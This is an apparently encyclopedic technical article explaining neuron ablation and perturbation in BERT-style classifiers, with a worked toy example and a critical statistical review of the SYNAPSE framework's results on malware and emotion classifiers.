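# Ablating and perturbing neurons without retraining to test the internal robustness of Transformer classifiers

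## Encoder classifiers, neurons, and how a neuron is ablated or perturbed

A Transformer classifier is a neural network that assigns a whole input, such as a sentence, an image or a log of system calls, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its accuracy on test inputs does not show which internal parts its decisions depend on. One way to find out is to overwrite a component's output while the network runs, without changing the trained weights, and count how many predictions change. The intervention is an *ablation* if the new value carries no information about the current input, and a *perturbation* if it alters the original output without removing it, for instance by adding noise.

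The method took its present form in 2018, when Morcos, Barrett and colleagues clamped growing numbers of units in image classifiers to a fixed value (*On the importance of single directions for generalization*). Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels. A few months later, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reported that single units in image networks matter mainly for particular classes.

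An encoder classifier processes all parts of its input at once and passes a summary vector to a small output layer that picks the class. It is fast because it doesn't generate text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives a time of 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision for specialised decision models, including encoder classifiers, compared with half a second to five seconds for a large language model that generates its answer word by word. The guide lists content moderation and security triage among the uses.

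### One sentence through BERT

BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced at Google, is the standard example. Its smaller version, BERT-base, has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. Suppose someone trains it to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then gives it the sentence "The plot drags but the acting is superb."

A tokenizer with a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces first cuts the sentence into tokens. It puts a classification token, [CLS], in front and a separator at the end. If every word stays whole, that makes 11 tokens, counting the full stop. BERT turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers by adding learned vectors for the token, its position, and the segment it belongs to, since BERT can also take two sentences at a time.

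The 11 vectors then pass through 12 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. In the attention block, each of 12 heads computes, for every position, a set of weights over all 11 positions and returns a weighted average of vectors derived from them. This moves information between words, and in BERT it does so in both directions, so the vector for "plot" can take in information from "superb". The feed-forward block treats each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back to 768. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) uses a function that sets negative values to zero. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists GELU, a similar but smoother function, as the default for BERT.

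With $a$ for the vectors entering a layer, $g$ for the nonlinear function and LN for layer normalization, the equations in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) reduce to two lines:

$$c = \mathrm{LN}\big(a + \mathrm{Att}(a)\big)$$

$$a' = \mathrm{LN}\big(c + W_2\, g(W_1 c + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

Both lines add a block's output to its input. The 768 numbers at each position therefore work as a running total to which every block contributes, and researchers call this total the *residual stream*. The normalization step keeps its scale under control. As Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, write it out, LayerNorm takes the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the 768 coordinates at one position, standardises each coordinate, and applies a learned scale $\gamma_j$ and shift $\beta_j$:

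$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta_j$$

BERT normalizes after each residual addition, whereas GPT-2 normalizes before each block. This order matters when changing a single coordinate. A change before LayerNorm shifts $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, which immediately alters the other 767 coordinates too. If the change is instead made to the layer's final output, the other coordinates stay intact until the next layer mixes them.

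After layer 12, the classifier keeps only the vector at the [CLS] position and discards the other ten. The [CLS] token doesn't stand for any word in the review, so all the information its vector holds about the review comes through attention. Devlin and colleagues multiply this vector by a weight matrix $W$ with one row of 768 weights per class, which gives one score, or *logit*, per class. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Common software passes the [CLS] vector through another linear layer and a tanh function before this multiplication, according to the library documentation quoted in *Where to pick-up embedding data from BERT model?*, a Hugging Face forum thread. Devlin and colleagues warn that the vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence until fine-tuning, the further training on labelled examples that adjusts all of BERT's weights to the task.

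### Two things called a neuron

Switching off 10% of the neurons in BERT-base can mean two different things, because researchers define *neuron* in two ways. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, trace the definitions to two research traditions. Researchers who train simple classifiers on a model's internal vectors call any single coordinate of a hidden state a neuron. Some researchers who reverse-engineer the model's computation use the word only for the units inside the feed-forward block, after the nonlinearity. This section calls the hidden coordinate a *neuron* and the unit inside the block a *feed-forward neuron*. BERT-base has 12 × 768 = 9,216 neurons and 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 feed-forward neurons.

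Neuron counts are easy to mix up, even within one paper. *SYNAPSE* (Sánchez Ochoa, Martínez Beltrán and Huertas Celdrán, 2026), a framework for testing encoder classifiers by silencing neurons, selects $k = \lfloor p \cdot H \cdot L \rfloor$ neurons, where $p$ is the share to silence, $H$ is the hidden size and $L$ is the number of layers. For BERT-base, 10% is 921 of 9,216 neurons. But the paper's table of model specifications lists 36,864 neurons for BERT-base, and 10% of that would be 3,686.

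A theoretical reason to prefer feed-forward neurons is that the function $g$ acts on each of them separately, so each has its own mathematical role. Hidden coordinates mostly interact with other parts of the network through matrix multiplications, which can use a rotated mixture of coordinates as easily as the coordinates themselves. According to a March 2023 item on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, single coordinates of the residual stream should therefore have no special significance, but experiments have found otherwise. BERT's LayerNorm already breaks the rotational symmetry by giving every coordinate its own $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$.

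An experiment must also specify the token positions at which it changes a neuron. Each of the 9,216 neurons has a value at every position, so the 11-token review produces 101,376 values. Changing a neuron only at [CLS] is much milder than changing it everywhere, because the other ten positions keep their original values and [CLS] can recover the same information from them in the next layer.

### What replaces the neuron's value

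Write $h_i(x)$ for the activation of neuron $i$ on input $x$, and $\tilde h_i(x)$ for the value that the researcher puts in its place. Four replacements cover most of the literature:

- Zero ablation: $\tilde h_i(x) = 0$.
- Mean ablation: $\tilde h_i(x) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x' \in D} h_i(x')$, the average over a dataset $D$.
- Resample ablation: $\tilde h_i(x) = h_i(x')$, where $x'$ is another input drawn at random.
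- Additive noise, which is a perturbation: $\tilde h_i(x) = h_i(x) + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$.

Zero ablation is the easiest to implement but the hardest to justify, because an activation of zero has no special meaning in the network, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If a neuron's activation is normally around 5, setting it to zero gives the later layers a value they have never received from it, rather than turning it "off". Mean and resample ablation stay closer to normal values. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that both delete the information that varies across the dataset and keep what is constant across it. If every text in $D$ is an English film review, a mean-ablated neuron still carries whatever information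 it held about English and about film reviews.

Each ablation method leaves choices that can change a result. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, average over 20,000 samples separately for each token position, but leave the first position alone because its activation does not depend on the input. That is true when each token attends only to earlier tokens, but not in BERT, where the first position is [CLS], the one that matters most. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, resample from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels, which is harsher than taking a value from another genuine input. For their own methods, Li and Janson use the constant that minimises the loss, and Pochinkov and colleagues use the neuron's most frequent value. In the image networks of Morcos and colleagues,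 clamping units to their mean hurt accuracy more than clamping them to zero, so zero is not always the most harmful value.

Noise with $\sigma = 1$ is negligible for a neuron whose activations range over hundreds but enormous for one whose activations vary by 0.1. Morcos and colleagues therefore scaled the noise to each unit's variance.

Whatever value replaces the activation, ablation tests whether a component is *necessary* for a behaviour. To test whether it is *sufficient*, researchers copy its activation from a run that produces the behaviour into a run that does not. Copying activations between runs is called *activation patching*, and resample ablation is one direction of it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a small example to show that the two tests can disagree. If an output needs both components A and B, ablating either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either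 component is enough, ablating only one has no effect, even though both carry the signal. So when ablating a neuron changes no predictions, the neuron may be unused, or another neuron may carry the same signal.

### A worked example with three neurons

Shrink the [CLS] vector from 768 coordinates to three and drop the extra tanh layer, and the arithmetic fits on a page. The output layer has two classes, with these weights and no bias:

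| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Negative | −1 | 2 | 3 |

Review A, which is positive, produces the activations (2, 1, 3). Its positive logit is 2·2 − 1·1 + 3·3 = 12 and its negative logit is −1·2 + 2·1 + 3·3 = 9, so the classifier answers "positive", with a softmax probability of 95%. Review B, which is negative, produces (1, 2, 1), with logits 3 and 6, and the classifier answers "negative". Zero-ablating each neuron in turn gives:

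| Ablated | Review A: logits (pos., neg.) | Answer | Review B: logits (pos., neg.) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 9 | positive | 3, 6 | negative |
| Neuron 1 | 8, 11 | **negative** | 1, 7 | negative |
| Neuron 2 | 13, 7 | positive | 5, 2 | **positive** |
| Neuron 3 | 3, 0 | positive | 0, 3 | negative |

Neuron 1 is necessary for the positive answer and neuron 2 for the negative one. Neuron 3 has the largest weights in the table, but removing it flips no predictions because it shifts both logits by the same amount, which is nine points for review A. The class depends only on the gap between the logits, $3h_1 - 3h_2$, which does not include neuron 3's activation.

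Whether ablating neuron 1 flips the answer can depend on the replacement value. In review A, replacing the neuron's activation with a constant $c$ leaves a gap of $3c - 3$, so the answer flips whenever $c$ is below 1. Suppose neuron 1's activation is 0 on half of all reviews and 3 on the other half. Zero ablation flips the answer. Mean ablation inserts 1.5, which leaves a gap of 1.5 and does not flip it. Resample ablation inserts 0 or 3 with equal probability, so it flips the answer in half of the draws. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) notes that, in general, mean ablation uses the average activation, while resampling averages the effects of many different activations. Additive noise with $\sigma = 1$ flips the answer when $\varepsilon$ falls below −1, which happens about 16% of the time.

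*Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) notes that fixing a neuron at a constant $c$ is the same as deleting it and adjusting the biases of the next layer. Here, fixing neuron 1 at 1.5 adds 3 to the positive logit and −1.5 to the negative one for every review.

### Running the test on a full-sized classifier

With 9,216 neurons, there are too many combinations to test, so an experiment begins by ranking the neurons. Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues record the [CLS] vector at every layer, train a *linear probe* (a simple linear classifier) on these values, and treat neurons with large probe weights as important. They then choose how many of the top neurons to change, change them while the model runs on the test set, and record the score. Finally, they remove the intervention and recompute the baseline score to check that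 the model is unchanged. The ranking uses a separate split of the data, because ranking and scoring on the same examples would favor neurons that happen to matter for those examples and exaggerate the damage.

The intervention is usually a short function called a *forward hook*. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, the hook runs each time a module has computed its output, and if it returns a new value, that value replaces the output. Registering the hook returns a handle, and calling `handle.remove()` removes the hook. The function documented there registers a global hook that runs on every module, but for ablation one normally attaches a hook to a single layer with `register_forward_hook`.

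Suppose neuron 5,000 is chosen from the ranking. Blicharz and Grunwald number the neurons from zero and place neuron $i$ in layer $\lfloor i/768 \rfloor + 1$ at coordinate $i \bmod 768$, so this neuron is coordinate 392 of layer 7. A hook on layer 7 receives an array of 11 × 768 values, sets coordinate 392 to zero at the [CLS] position, and returns the array. Layers 8 to 12 then compute from the altered values. The coordinate does not stay at zero, because layer 8 adds its own output to it and normalizes again. Keeping it at zero throughout requires a hook on every layer. Some studies do not intervene while the model is running. Blicharz and Grunwald edit the 9,216 recorded values and pass them to a probe, so a change at layer 7 does not affect layer 8. The result therefore describes what the probe uses rather than how BERT would behave if the neuron were altered during a run.

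The *robustness curve* plots performance $R(p)$ against the share $p$ of neurons ablated, or against the strength of the noise. It starts at the intact model's score. If zero or mean ablation replaces the whole final [CLS] vector, the classifier predicts the same class for every input, so accuracy ends at that class's share of the test set. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, as with the cumulative ablation curves that *AL2* (2020) uses to compare training methods. Pochinkov and colleagues measured such curves by ablating randomly chosen neurons inside the attention heads in steps of 10%. Under zero ablation, a vision Transformer's accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 image classes, fell from 80% to 49% with half of those neurons ablated, and to under 1% with 90% ablated.

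The shape of the curve depends on the order of removal as well as on the model. The three-neuron classifier makes this easy to see. Accuracy on reviews A and B, with a tie counted as "positive", comes out as follows:

| Order of removal | 0 ablated | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest summed absolute weight first (3, 1, 2) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Largest weight difference between classes first (1, 2, 3) | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
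| Random, average over all choices | 100% | 67% | 50% | 50% |

Removing a random neuron (bottom row) does more damage than removing the top-ranked one (top row), so the ranking is wrong about which neuron matters most. Without the bottom row, the result could be misread as showing that the classifier tolerates the loss of its most important neuron. The toy weights are extreme, since a penalty on large weights during training would discourage giving neuron 3 two equal weights of 3, but real rankings need the same comparison. It is called the *random control* and applies the same intervention to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

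The random comparison needs several draws, because any single draw may hit important neurons by luck. Morcos and colleagues averaged over 10 random orders, Blicharz and Grunwald drew 20 random sets, and Kovaleva and colleagues averaged 1,000 random draws. More draws also allow a stronger conclusion. If the ranking were uninformative, the ranked set would have a 1 in 21 chance, just under 5%, of doing more damage than all 20 random sets, and a 1 in 1,001 chance of doing more damage than all 1,000. Ablating equal numbers of neurons may still disturb the network unequally, since highly ranked neurons may have larger activations than random ones. Some studies therefore compare against a scrambled perturbation of the same size instead.

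### Training-free testing, and how it differs from pruning

*Training-free* means that the classifier's own weights get no further training after the ablation or perturbation. The classifier has already been trained, as with a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews, and the experimenter may well train a probe to rank its neurons. A temporary edit to the weights can still qualify. Kovaleva and colleagues set $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ to zero in the last LayerNorm of every layer, which makes coordinate $j$ of each layer's output zero at every position. A hook that zeroes the same coordinate in every layer's output at every position would have the same effect.

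Pruning also removes parts of a network, usually to make it smaller or faster while preserving its performance. A common method deletes the weights with the smallest magnitudes and then retrains the rest. Retraining lets the remaining weights compensate for the deleted ones, so the final score measures how well the network can learn the task without the deleted parts, not how much the original model relied on them.

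Kovaleva and colleagues disabled two unusual coordinates in BERT-base, either before or after fine-tuning. On STS-B, a benchmark in which the model rates how similar two sentences are, the intact model scored 88.8. Disabling the two coordinates after fine-tuning lowered the score by 44.1 points, while disabling random pairs of other coordinates did not lower it on average. Disabling the same two coordinates before fine-tuning, so that training could compensate, lowered the score by 1.6 points. Testing only with retraining would therefore make these coordinates seem nearly dispensable, even though the already fine-tuned classifier loses half its score without them.

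### Damage inside the model and changes to its input

A robustness curve from ablation measures *internal robustness*, which is how well a model tolerates internal damage while the input stays the same. Most work on robustness studies altered inputs, such as misspelt words, blurred images, or changes that an attacker has computed to cause an error. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues tested a BERT classifier that recognises malware from system calls. When they silenced the top-ranked 30% of its neurons, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.686, compared with 0.683 for the undamaged model. They also attacked the input with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every value in the input vectors by a small step in the direction that raises the loss. The weakest attack they report lowered the score to 0.512.

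The worked example suggests why. Review A keeps its answer when neuron 3 falls from 3 to 0, because that change, though large, has no effect on the output. An altered review that lowered neuron 1 by 0.6 and raised neuron 2 by 0.6 would flip the answer, because both shifts push the gap the same way. An attacker with access to gradients can search for such combinations, whereas ablation sets each listed neuron to zero regardless of which way that pushes the answer. There is also no common unit for comparing the ablation of 30% of the neurons with a given step in the input vectors, so the two scores cannot show that a model is more robust to internal changes than to input changes. The internal test is the closer match for some failures, such as a memory error during inference that corrupts intermediate values but leaves the input unchanged.

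## SYNAPSE: silencing neurons in malware and emotion classifiers

In March 2026, Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues at the University of Murcia released SYNAPSE and tested it on four malware detectors and an emotion classifier. They concluded that these models spread the information they need over broad, overlapping sets of neurons rather than keeping it in a few specialised ones. That may well be true, but the published tables support it only weakly, mainly because they include no random control and the test sets seem to have had only 50 or 60 examples.

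### From [CLS] vectors to a list of neurons

SYNAPSE ranks neurons with a linear probe trained on the [CLS] vectors from every layer except the embedding and output layers. It excludes the output layer because each unit there stands for one class, so any change would trivially alter the prediction. It uses only the [CLS] position to save time and storage, since a log of system calls can contain thousands of tokens. For a 12-layer model reading 4,096 tokens, this means saving 9,216 numbers per log instead of about 38 million.

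The probe gives each neuron $i$ a weight $\theta_{c,i}$ for each class $c$. The framework ranks neurons globally by

$$s_i = \sum_c |\theta_{c,i}|$$

and ranks them for a single class by $|\theta_{c,i}|$ alone. The idea goes back to Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, who used probe weights to find neurons that encode grammatical categories in translation and language models. Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani (2023), in *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models*, presented an open-source toolkit for this kind of analysis, and SYNAPSE adapts it.

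SYNAPSE silences the top $k = \lfloor p \cdot H \cdot L \rfloor$ neurons, where $p$ is the fraction to silence, $H$ is the number of neurons per layer and $L$ is the number of layers. At 5%, this is ⌊0.05 × 768 × 12⌋ = 460 neurons for BERT and 230 for DistilBERT, a compressed BERT with six layers. A narrower option silences neurons only in the last layer, where 5% is 38 neurons. Hooks set the chosen neurons to zero during the test.

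Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues describe three ways of silencing:

- Global undirected silencing takes neurons from the global ranking, to test the model's overall stability.
- Global directed silencing takes the neurons with the most influence on one class, to test whether the model can still recognise that class.
- Per-class silencing also takes neurons from one class's ranking, and looks for side effects on the other classes.

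Directed and per-class silencing differ in purpose more than in mechanism, and the results contain a single set of class-targeted runs.

Other interventions leave the neurons in place. One adds normally distributed noise to the top-ranked neurons of the [CLS] vector at each layer. Another, the *logit bias*, adds a constant $b$ to the logit of a chosen class just before the softmax. The framework can also edit the output layer's weights for the length of a run. With $S$ for the top-ranked coordinates and $c^\star$ for the class the experimenter wants to promote, the edit is

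$$W'_{c^\star,j} = W_{c^\star,j} + \Delta \quad \text{for } j \in S.$$

A "balanced" version lowers the same weights for the other classes, a suppression version weakens one competing class, and a bias-only version changes the output layer's bias instead of $W$. For comparison, the framework attacks the input as well, either with random noise in the word vectors or with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For input vectors $e$, step size $\epsilon$ and loss $\mathcal{L}$, FGSM produces

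$$e' = e + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_e \mathcal{L}\big)$$

### Malware on a radio sensor

The malware detectors follow Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models on more than a terabyte of system calls in *Transfer Learning in Pre-Trained Large Language Models for Malware Detection* (2024). System calls are requests that programs make to the operating system, for instance to open a file. The calls came from a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, working as a radio-spectrum sensor. The device ran either normally or with one of four pieces of malware: the botnet client Bashlite, the rootkit Bdvl, the backdoor TheTick, or the ransomware RansomwarePoC. The classifier identifies which of these five conditions produced a log.

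Each log file covers ten seconds and holds about 23,000 calls after cleaning. BERT and DistilBERT process at most 512 tokens, or about a fifth of a second of activity even at one token per call. BigBird and Longformer process 4,096 tokens, which is feasible because most of their tokens attend to only some of the others. The longer input helps, with Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues measuring F1 scores of 0.87 for BigBird and 0.86 for Longformer, against 0.65 for BERT and 0.59 for DistilBERT.

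Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues then silenced growing shares of the globally top-ranked neurons. These are the weighted F1 scores, which average the F1 of each class in proportion to its number of test examples:

| Share silenced | BERT | DistilBERT | BigBird | Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.683 | 0.608 | 0.785 | 0.852 |
| 5% | 0.686 | 0.608 | 0.806 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 0.686 | 0.608 | 0.815 | 0.871 |
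| 20% | 0.686 | 0.608 | 0.832 | 0.852 |
| 30% | 0.686 | 0.608 | 0.735 | 0.768 |
| 50% | 0.575 | 0.608 | 0.581 | 0.535 |
| 75% | 0.482 | 0.499 | 0.246 | 0.097 |
| 95% | 0.147 | 0.311 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

The SYNAPSE paper states in advance that a sharp fall in the curve after minimal silencing would mean that the model relies on a small group of neurons, while a gradual fall would mean that knowledge is widely distributed. The curves fall gradually, so the paper concludes that the information is distributed and redundant. It also describes BigBird's score at 50% silencing as close to a coin flip. This understates the model's performance, because random guessing among five classes of similar size would score around 0.2.

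### Emotions in text

The second test uses a public BERT model fine-tuned on GoEmotions, a set of texts labelled with 28 emotion categories. Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues kept texts whose only label was one of six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise), and took the highest of those six logits as the model's answer. Silencing 60% of the neurons lowered the model's weighted F1 from 0.860 to 0.300.

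SYNAPSE interprets this collapse as a sign of "strong reliance on distributed representations". That is hard to reconcile with its malware results, where it took the absence of a collapse as the sign of distribution. Both interpretations can be true, since a model might tolerate losing a fifth of a distributed code and fail after losing three fifths. But if both a large and a small drop in performance count as evidence for the hypothesis, the size of the drop doesn't test it. Comparing the drop with the one caused by silencing other neurons could test it.

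Silencing the neurons of a single emotion sometimes raised the score, to 0.882 in the best run. Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues suggest that selective silencing may remove redundancy or spurious correlations. A simpler explanation is that 0.882 is the highest of many noisy scores, which will usually beat the baseline by chance. The scores are noisier when the model classifies fewer texts.

### How many test examples there were

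Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues describe the emotion test set as a balanced "mini-evaluation set", whose size can only be inferred from their percentages. One edit of the output layer moved 8 predictions (16%) to the target emotion, and a harsher edit moved 29 (58%). Both figures imply a total of 50.

This 50 probably excludes texts that already belonged to the target emotion. In the same two runs, the model assigned 30% and 65% of all texts to the target, and 65% of 50 is not a whole number. Sixty texts, ten for each emotion, fit all four figures, because 10 + 8 is 30% of 60 and 10 + 29 is 65% of 60.

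The malware test set also seems to have been small. Every accuracy in the runs that alter the output is a multiple of 2%, as expected with 50 logs. The baseline F1 scores of BERT and Longformer reappear in those tables to four decimal places, so the silencing runs probably used the same 50 logs.

The last row of the silencing table offers another check. Suppose a damaged model names the same class for every log, and that class makes up a share $s$ of the test set. Its precision is $s$ and its recall is 1, so its F1 is $2s/(1+s)$. Every other class scores zero. The weighted F1 is then

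$$\frac{2s^2}{1+s},$$

which comes to 0.079 when the class has 11 of 50 logs. BigBird and Longformer both scored exactly that with 95% of their neurons silenced. They had most likely stopped telling the logs apart altogether.

Test sets of this size leave wide margins of error. The usual 95% margin for an accuracy $\hat p$ measured on $N$ examples is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}.$$

If F1 is treated as accuracy, a score of 0.86 has a margin of about ±9 points with 60 texts and ±10 with 50. At 0.30, the margin is about ±12 points with 60 texts and ±13 with 50. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulations to show that the formula behind these margins gives intervals that are too narrow on small test sets. Even with 100 examples, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. One of the alternatives they recommend is the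 Wilson interval, which runs from 76% to 93% for 52 correct answers out of 60.

A comparison before and after silencing is more precise, because both runs use the same examples and only those whose outcome changes count. If silencing made no real difference, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The probability of all changes going the same way would then be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6%, for five changes and 3% for six. At the conventional 5% threshold, a drop is therefore significant only if silencing makes the classifier wrong on at least six examples it previously got right. That is a drop of 12 points of accuracy on 50 logs or 10 points on 60 texts. If some examples improve, the drop has to be larger.

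The fall from 0.860 to 0.300 on the emotion task passes easily because it corresponds to about 34 of 60 texts, but the best run, at 0.882, does not pass because a single text is worth 1.7 points. In the malware table, no model's change passes with up to 30% of neurons silenced. At 50%, BigBird's loss of 20 points and Longformer's loss of 32 clearly pass, while BERT's loss of 11 falls just short. These judgements are approximate because F1 and accuracy do not change by exactly the same amount.

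### Redundant neurons or unused ones

When the framework silences up to 30% of their top-ranked neurons, the malware classifiers show little loss of performance that a test on 50 logs could detect. The remaining neurons may carry the same information, or the ranking may pick neurons the classifiers barely use. Silencing randomly chosen neurons would help distinguish these explanations, but Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues do not report such a control.

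If silencing a random 30% of BERT's neurons (2,764) also left its F1 at 0.686, the result would not be specific to important neurons. This control would have required only extra runs, because the hooks accept any list of neurons.

Dalvi and colleagues made this kind of comparison in early work on the method, ablating neurons from both the top and the bottom of their rankings. One ranking ordered a translation model's neurons by how closely each matched a neuron in independently trained copies of the model. Removing the top 50 lowered BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Ablating neurons by probe rankings for grammatical categories damaged translation less, an early sign that a probe can miss neurons that matter for the task. More recently, Blicharz and Grunwald included random controls in their study of BERT neurons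 for detecting AI-written text. Patching their selected neurons changed the probe's predictions at least seven times as often as patching random ones.

A ranking by summed absolute weights may be unreliable for three reasons. It gives a high score to a neuron that pushes every class equally, like neuron 3 in the worked example, which never changed an answer. It can also overrate neurons with small activations, since a probe needs larger weights for them to have the same effect. Finally, because each layer adds to a running total, coordinate 392 carries much the same information after layer 7 as after layer 8, and the probe can put its weight on either copy. If the weight is on the earlier copy, silencing the [CLS] value there may do little harm, because later layers can recover the information from other tokens.

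Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues specify the [CLS] position for their noise test, but for silencing they mention only "the encoder output". This leaves it unclear which positions the hooks silenced. Zeroing a neuron at every position would be a much harsher test than zeroing it only at [CLS].

#### DistilBERT's flat curve

DistilBERT's score is 0.608 for the intact model and stays the same to three decimals through five successive rounds of silencing, up to 50%. Taken at face value, this makes it the most redundant of the four models.

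A footnote to another table suggests a different explanation. Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues left DistilBERT out of the bias-only attack because the probe had given all the model's neurons zero importance. If the global ranking came from that probe, every neuron was tied, and the order of silencing depended on how the software breaks ties. If the software kept the neurons in their original order, silencing 50% of them would have silenced layers 1 to 3 and left layers 4 to 6 intact.

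If training penalises large weights too heavily, all of a probe's weights can shrink to zero. Dalvi and colleagues measured this effect in a probe that recognises English parts of speech. The probe reached 94.01% accuracy without a penalty. When they raised either of two penalty terms far enough, accuracy fell to 14.30% regardless of the other term, as one would expect if the probe had stopped using its inputs. This may have happened with DistilBERT, but that is a guess.

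The footnote can't describe every DistilBERT run, though. The class-targeted runs below gave five different overall scores for the five classes. If every neuron had zero importance, those runs would all have silenced the same neurons, unless the software broke ties at random. The footnote also excludes DistilBERT from the bias-only edit, which changes no neuron's weight, yet the results include DistilBERT for two edits that need a ranking to choose which output weights to change. So either the probe differed between runs or the footnote is wrong. Until that is settled, the flat curve is not evidence of redundancy.

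#### Scores that rise under damage

BigBird's score rises from 0.785 to 0.832 as silencing increases from zero to 20%, and Longformer's rises from 0.852 to 0.871 at 10%. These gains amount to about two logs for BigBird and one for Longformer, well within chance, so they don't show that the top-ranked neurons were hurting performance.

BigBird's gain from silencing may not be real, because the intact model scores 0.785 in the silencing table but 0.8306 in the baseline table. Of the scores at 5%, 10% and 20% silencing, two are one or two points below the higher figure and the third matches it. The size of every later loss also depends on which baseline is used. At 30% silencing, BigBird has lost 5 points from the lower baseline and almost 10 from the higher one.

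### Silencing one class at a time

If a class depends on its own group of neurons, silencing that group should hurt it more than the rest. The next table gives the final F1 of the targeted class, with the weighted F1 over all five classes in brackets:

| Targeted class | BERT | DistilBERT | BigBird | Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bdvl | 0.167 (0.166) | 0.444 (0.212) | 0.200 (0.220) | 0.364 (0.253) |
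| RansomwarePoC | 0.800 (0.528) | 0.909 (0.348) | 0.250 (0.071) | 0.000 (0.332) |
| TheTick | 0.000 (0.242) | 0.730 (0.489) | 0.000 (0.034) | 0.588 (0.425) |
| Normal | 0.923 (0.455) | 0.000 (0.481) | 0.222 (0.326) | 0.400 (0.384) |
| Bashlite | 0.533 (0.328) | 0.182 (0.195) | 0.000 (0.034) | 0.462 (0.355) |

Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues see "islands of specialization" here, and write that the class structure emerges from a "sparse subset of critical neurons". This is hard to reconcile with their main conclusion that no isolated groups exist. The results don't show much specialisation either. In 12 of the 20 runs, the targeted class ended up with a higher score than the model as a whole. For example, when the framework silenced BERT's most important neurons for normal traffic, the score for normal traffic ended at 0.923 and the overall score at 0.455. Some classes are easier than others to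 begin with, so a proper comparison needs each class's score before any silencing and the drop in that score when the framework silences another class's neurons.

Several of the zeros reflect a general breakdown of the classifier. BigBird scores zero on TheTick and on Bashlite, but its overall score in both runs is only 0.034. By the formula above, a model gets that score if it assigns all 50 logs to a single class that contains 7 of them. It then scores zero on the other four classes, regardless of which class's neurons were silenced. DistilBERT's zero on normal traffic is a better candidate for a selective effect, because its overall score stayed at 0.481.

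TheTick gets the most attention because an attacker could use a gap in the detection of one backdoor. In BigBird, silencing the top 40% of neurons for TheTick brought the class's F1 to zero without noticeable harm to the other classes. But TheTick was already a weak class before the silencing. When Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues tested their BigBird model, it recognised 60% of TheTick logs and misclassified 35% as normal traffic, while its recall on every other class was at least 88%. A class this close to the boundary with another is likely to fail first under almost any disturbance. According to Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues, TheTick also suffered when the framework silenced neurons for other classes, which suggests that its failure is due more to a small margin than to neurons specific to it.

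The other arguments for overlap are indirect. Damage to one class often spreads to others, but either overlap or general damage to the [CLS] vector could explain this. SYNAPSE also reports that individual neurons had positive activations for up to three classes. A positive activation does not mean that a neuron supports a class, since that depends on the weights applied to its activation. SYNAPSE could have measured overlap by counting the neurons shared by the class rankings and comparing that count with the number expected by chance.

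### Noise in the neurons and in the input

The noise test is more favourable to the idea of a distributed code. Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues added noise to the top-ranked 60% of neurons. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, larger than the highest activations they observed, which were around 0.6 to 0.7. BigBird still scored 0.762 and Longformer 0.744, compared with 0.581 and 0.535 with half their neurons silenced.

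This result is expected if many neurons share the signal. Suppose 100 neurons each add one point to the logit of the right class. Silencing them removes all 100 points, whereas adding independent noise of one point to each typically shifts the total by only about 10, because the noise partly cancels. If a single neuron carried the whole signal, the noise on it would not cancel. However, the result would look the same if the classifier made little use of the noisy neurons, so the missing random control matters here too. The noise also reached only the [CLS] position, leaving the information at every other position intact.

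In the table, Longformer lost 11 points and DistilBERT less than 3, from 0.608 to 0.581, although Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues write in the accompanying text that DistilBERT had the largest drop. BERT scored 0.742, 6 points above its intact score, a difference that could again be due to chance. On the emotion task, noise of the same strength lowered the score to 0.630, which they mark as an estimate.

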